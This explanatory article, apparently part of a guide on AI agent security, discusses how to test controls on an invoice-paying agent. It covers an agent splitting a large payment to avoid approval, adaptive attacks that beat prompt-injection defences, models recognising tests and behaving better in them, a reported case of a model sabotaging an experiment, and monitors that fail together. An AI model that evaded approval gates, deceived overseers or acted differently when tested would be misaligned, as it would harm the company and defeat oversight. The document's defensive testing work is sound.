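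A missing link can be more informative. If none of the 25 frameworks had a control against splitting a transaction to avoid approval, the invoice company would know it had to write its own. But the crosswalk could show this only if one of OWASP's lists had a separate entry for that behaviour. Split payments currently fall under rogue agents, along with every other way an agent might depart from its purpose, and a single match marks the whole entry as covered, as in King and colleagues' count of OWASP categories.

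## Ways to test whether controls cover a failure

The invoice company has several ways to check whether an approval rule would have held back the $27,000, from reading the policy to having an agent break it on purpose.

### NIST's three assessment methods

NIST's general catalogue has a companion, SP 800-53A, which explains how to assess controls.

*Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, a set of notes on the publication, defines its three methods. Examining means inspecting or studying a document, mechanism or activity. Interviewing means discussing it with people in the organisation. Testing means running a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one.

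At the invoice company, an assessor could examine the approval policy, interview the manager about it, and test the software by requesting a payment of $12,000. The original approval gate would pass all three checks because the policy sets a $10,000 limit, the manager knows it, and the software holds the payment.

The "specified conditions" are the weak point, because someone has to think of specifying a large invoice, a deadline and an absent manager. Assessors also choose how widely to look. NIST describes basic coverage as a representative sample, but for this company's payments that would be mostly small bills that nobody has a reason to split. The $12,000 test illustrates NIST's (2021) caution that control assessments aren't about checklists or simple pass/fail results.

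### From reading the policy to breaking it

The table lists five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest:

| Method | What the invoice company would do | What a good result establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Read the approval policy | Someone wrote a rule for this risk | Whether the software applies it |
| Installation check | Inspect the live settings and request $12,000 | The control is switched on | Whether an agent can get around it |
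| Trials with known attacks | Replay planted invoices and split payments that others have reported | The control stops those cases | Whether it stops new variants |
| Trials with an adaptive attacker | Explain the control to a tester, who keeps trying to beat it | The control withstood that tester's efforts | What a better tester would find |
| Seeded misbehaviour | Have an agent split payments on purpose, in among ordinary work | How often the company catches it | How often the real agent would do it |

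Even the first two can be rigorous. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) score each control from 0 to 3 by inspecting files such as build logs, vulnerability scans and deployment settings. Fixed rules then turn the scores into a rating of how feasible each MITRE ATLAS attack technique would be. Anyone who enters the same scores gets the same ratings, which makes the result easy to audit.

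But the ratings can improve without anyone attacking anything. In one experiment on five open-source projects, Huang and colleagues set a group of controls to the top score and recalculated. The summary risk index for KServe, a program for running AI models, fell from 198 to 184. They say that their ratings aren't probabilities and that the method doesn't model attackers who adapt. It also leaves out unintended failures, so it wouldn't assess the misread invoice and probably wouldn't assess the split payment.

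Trials with known attacks test the control in operation and are easy to repeat after every software update. But developers can tune a defence to those particular attacks. A filter tuned to the wording of last year's planted invoices might block all of them and miss one with new wording.

An adaptive attacker studies a defence before attacking it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). For most of these defences, the original papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded. But when attackers adapted to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The defences had not changed, so the earlier figures mostly reflected easier tests.

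The invoice company could tell a tester, "Get $27,000 to this supplier without anyone's approval." A good tester would soon think of splitting the payment to get around the original rule. To get around a limit on each invoice, the tester might record the invoice as three smaller ones, or email the supplier and ask for three separate bills. The second trick is harder to stop because the new bills would be genuine.

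Seeded misbehaviour answers a different question. The rate of undetected harm depends on two things:

rate of undetected harm = rate of misbehaviour × share of misbehaviour that the controls miss

If an agent rarely misbehaves, the company could wait years to learn the second number. Seeding measures it directly. Anthropic seeded its test of approval prompts with a dangerous command. The invoice company could connect a copy of its payment system to a fake bank, have a script send split payments on some Fridays, and count how many the staff and software catch.

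A script only carries out misconduct that its author imagined. An AI model told to misbehave can improvise, but it may refuse, or it may be clumsier than an agent that breaks a rule for its own reasons. A high catch rate is therefore better evidence when several people designed the seeded cases and some of the cases are subtle.

### Turning a threat into a test

A crosswalk entry can't fail a test because it doesn't predict anything. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to fix this by turning each threat finding into four things: a type of mitigation, a minimum security profile, a gate that software checks before the action, and the evidence it must record. For a finding that an agent might run unsafe code, the method calls for a sandbox, a high security profile, a gate that denies the command or requests approval,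 and a record of who ran what and where.

Each test specifies the person, agent, security profile and proposed action, along with the expected decision and record. The test fails if the software makes a different decision.

The split payment might become:

| Part | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Finding | The agent divides one invoice into payments below the approval limit |
| Mitigation | Base approval on the size of the invoice |
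| Minimum profile | Medium |
| Gate | Hold every payment on an invoice above $10,000 until a manager or deputy approves that invoice |
| Evidence | Invoice number and total, amount already paid, amount requested, decision, approver |
| Test that should block | Request $9,000 on the $27,000 invoice with no approval: held |
| Test that should pass | Request $9,000 on a $9,000 invoice: paid |

The profile is Medium because the paper's next level up, High, requires approval for every action with outside effects, including paying the $640 bill. The last test matters because a gate that held every payment would pass the other test.

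Tripathi and colleagues have a similar rule for computing budgets. When one agent hands work to several others at once, their combined budgets must fit within what remains. Checking each budget separately isn't enough, because the same remaining budget could be given to more than one agent. An approval limit on individual payments has the same flaw, since it doesn't check their total.

Tripathi and colleagues, who work at Volkswagen Digital Services and the truck maker Scania, tested their system on 612 sequences of actions. These contained 1,936 actions, 842 of which broke a policy. They compared it with a simpler system that checked only users' roles and lists of permitted tools.

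| Result | Roles and tool lists | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened in unsafe actions | 67.1% | 94.8% |
| Intervened in safe actions | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Completed the task | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Median delay per checked action | 38 milliseconds | 71 milliseconds |

The extra protection had fairly small drawbacks. However, "intervened" includes sending the action to a person, and people often approve things they shouldn't. The 798 interventions in unsafe actions were 619 denials, 121 requests for approval and 58 cases where the software made the agent save its work before its budget ran out. Denials alone stopped 73.5% of the unsafe actions. If reviewers wrongly approved 24% of the 121 requests, the rate with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, the overall figure would fall from 94.8% to about 91%.

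The system did worst on attempts to escape a sandbox or network restriction, where it intervened in 34 of 43 cases. Tripathi and colleagues trace the misses mostly to wrong or missing information, such as a document with the wrong label or an action without a risk tag. They distinguish unsafe actions that get through because the gate has wrong information from those that get through because it makes the wrong decision with correct information. Tests of the gate's logic address only the second kind. For example, they would not catch the invoice agent entering one $27,000 invoice as three $9,000 invoices, because the gate would correctly apply its rule to false records.

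The paper also includes a coverage score, which counts a threat as covered if any control blocks, monitors or merely records it. Tripathi and colleagues add that "coverage is not proof of security." That warning applies particularly to deception, because none of the six threats worked out in the paper's table and none of the nine kinds of unsafe action in its trials involve misaligned or deceptive agents. The researchers also built the test workload themselves, so an independent set of cases could give quite different results.

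### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose the company recreates the original Friday 300 times, with different suppliers and amounts, and the agent never splits a payment. If the agent's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

A higher failure rate would make a clean result even less likely, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, or about 10% after 30 clean trials and 0.1% after 3,000.

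Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on the volume of work and the harm each failure does. A company that handles 400 large invoices a year could average up to four split payments a year. That may be tolerable if each costs little and someone finds it quickly, but the same rate would be alarming for an agent that can delete a hospital's records.

The calculation assumes the trials are independent. If the company writes ten scenarios and runs each one 30 times, it learns much more about those ten than about any other scenario. In the extreme case where the agent always responds to a given scenario the same way, the company has only ten independent results, and the limit rises from 1% to about 26%.

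The result also applies only to cases like those tested. Three hundred trials with the manager at her desk provide almost no evidence of what happens when she is away. They don't cover a new model, a new tool or a rewritten instruction either, and suppliers often release new versions of their models. A practical response is to keep the scenarios and rerun them after each change, although 300 trials of a long task can be expensive.

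### When a model recognises the test

The calculation has a bigger problem if the agent can tell a test from real work and behaves better in the test, because the trials then no longer represent the cases the company cares about.

Suppose the agent recognises 90% of the tests and never misbehaves when it does. Only 30 of the 300 trials would then show how it behaves at work, and 30 trials without a failure put its failure rate there below about 10%, not 1%. If the agent recognises every test, the trials put no limit on that rate. The company usually can't tell how many tests the agent recognised, because the result in each case is 300 trials with no failures.

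There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an AUROC of 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing. Models did better on transcripts of agents using tools than on ordinary chats. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, so the best current models would probably score higher.

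Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. The models they studied took fewer covert actions when their reasoning treated the situation as a test. The effect is less clear in the AI lab scenario described earlier, where Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes sabotaged the experiment even when it suspected a test. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though bad results are still worth taking seriously.

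The company can make the test harder for the agent to recognise by replaying a real Friday's inbox, including its untidy attachments and irrelevant newsletters, instead of inventing a scenario with one suspicious invoice. It can also search the agent's written reasoning for mentions of a test and analyse those runs separately, but this helps only when the agent writes down its suspicion.

Some tests depend less on the agent's honesty. The company can use a script instead of a model to send the split payments and check whether the payment software holds them. The result is valid even if the agent recognises every test.

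### When two controls fail together

Companies often layer controls in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose an AI reviewer and a manager each miss 10% of improper payments. If their misses are independent, both miss the same payment in only 1% of cases:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

If the two controls miss exactly the same payments, their joint miss rate is 10%, and the second control adds nothing. The true rate can be anywhere from 1% to 10%, or below 1% if each control tends to catch what the other misses.

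Tripathi and colleagues' formula for the risk that remains after several controls multiplies the controls' miss rates in this way, so it assumes that the controls fail independently. They use the formula only to rank actions that have already passed the fixed rules, so a wrong estimate does less damage. A company that used the same arithmetic to justify removing a fixed rule would take a much bigger risk.

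Two controls are likely to fail together when they rely on the same evidence. If the agent falsely writes that the supplier agreed to instalments, the claim could mislead both the AI reviewer and the manager. A payment gate that reads the invoice total and a clerk who phones the supplier share less evidence. Two AI reviewers built on the same model may also miss the same errors, even if they see different records.

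The company can measure how often both controls miss the same case by testing them on the same set of planted improper payments. If it plants 200, each control might miss 20. If the misses were independent, about two payments would get past both controls. If 15 get past both, the joint miss rate is 7.5%, and the company would probably gain more from a different kind of control than from a third reviewer.

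### Checking the threat list for omissions

All these tests start from a failure someone has already named, so a company could test every entry on its list perfectly and still lose money to a failure that isn't on the list.

One check is to compare the list with incidents that have happened elsewhere. OWASP did this for its 2026 Top 10 for language models. ReversingLabs, a security vendor, reports that the project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort them by risk.

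The expert vote still counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders explained that one noisy year of data shouldn't overrule hundreds of practitioners, but that a quarter was enough to move an entry when the two disagreed widely. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), another vendor's account that quotes the document, describes where they agreed and disagreed:

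| Risk | Experts and incident data | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Experts put it first; the data alone would have left it out of the top ten | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Agreed | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency (too many tools, permissions or decisions left to the model) | Largely agreed | 6 | 3 |
| Misinformation | Experts put it near the bottom; the data put it near the top | 9 | 7 |

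Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation for the first row: "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." This is plausible, especially since agents with more tools give attackers more to gain. But a low count could also mean that attackers rarely try prompt injection, or that victims don't notice or report it. We can't tell from incident counts alone which explanation is right, and the same argument could defend almost any risk that experts rank highly.

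The misinformation result is more useful for the invoice company. The category covers confident wrong answers, and Invicti quotes OWASP's warning that a wrong answer can now become "a wrong action". The agent that pays $9,400 on a $94 invoice is an example. Security experts may have ranked the risk low because it needs no attacker.

Incident data is more useful for correcting the order of a list than for finding missing entries. A vulnerability database records flaws in software, so it would miss a case like the three authorised payments of $9,000, where the software had no technical flaw. Sorting incidents into existing categories can also hide a new kind of failure inside an old one. The 1,075 incidents that the classifiers couldn't sort might be a good place to look for omissions, although many of the records may be too short to reveal anything.

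Near-miss reports can fill some of this gap. If the new gate holds a $9,000 payment, someone should ask why the agent requested it and whether the threat list includes that reason. Tripathi and colleagues propose turning each failed test into a stronger rule and a permanent new test, and a company could do the same with near-misses. But a near-miss is reported only if something catches it, so the company's original controls would have produced no reports for split payments.

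Structured hazard analysis doesn't need a previous incident. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers developed for complex systems such as aircraft, analysts take each action that keeps a system safe and ask how it could go wrong. The action here is holding a large payment for approval:

| STPA's question | Possible answer at the invoice company |
|---|---|
| What if the action doesn't happen when it should? | A large invoice goes out as several small payments |
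| What if it happens when it shouldn't? | The software holds a genuine instalment and the supplier goes unpaid |
| What if it happens too early, too late or in the wrong order? | The software holds the second payment after the first has gone |
| What if it stops too soon or lasts too long? | The hold expires over the weekend, before the manager returns |

A team can get from the first question to the split payment without assuming an attacker or a deceptive agent, but this is easy when the team already knows the answer. A team doing this for the first time might write "software fault" and move on, so the method works best with people who know how staff get around the rules. An accountant would probably think of split payments sooner than a security engineer.

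Two teams can also give a rough idea of how much a list leaves out. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards and another, working separately, finds 15, with ten in common. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, which suggests that it finds about half of all hazards and that there are about 30 in total. Together the teams found 25, so perhaps five are missing. This estimate also assumes that the teams' findings are independent. Two teams of security engineers may agree closely because they share blind spots, which would make the list look more complete than it is.

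### Certification based on tests

Most customers can't run hundreds of trials on every agent they buy, so some want a certificate from someone who has. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also offers insurance for agents. An outside auditor checks the vendor's policies and safeguards, and independent specialists test the agent at least every three months. The tests cover adversarial prompts, harmful or out-of-scope answers, hallucinations and unsafe tool calls.

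This is much stronger evidence than a crosswalk because testers have tried to make the agent fail. Repeating the tests also helps with agents that change often. The link to insurance gives the certifier some reason to care about real losses, but a company that sells certification also has a reason not to make it too hard to obtain.

The tests of tool calls come closest to catching the invoice agent's misconduct, but all three payments pass if the tester judges each call separately. To detect it, the tester would have to follow the whole invoice and know about the approval rule. The customer sets that rule, so a vendor's certificate may not cover it. The invoice company could buy a certified agent, connect it to a payment tool, set a $10,000 limit and end up with a combination that nobody has tested.

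Before relying on a certificate, the company could ask the vendor which version and tools the testers used, how many different scenarios they ran, whether they knew how the controls worked, and what failed. The company would still need to run the $27,000 Friday scenario itself.
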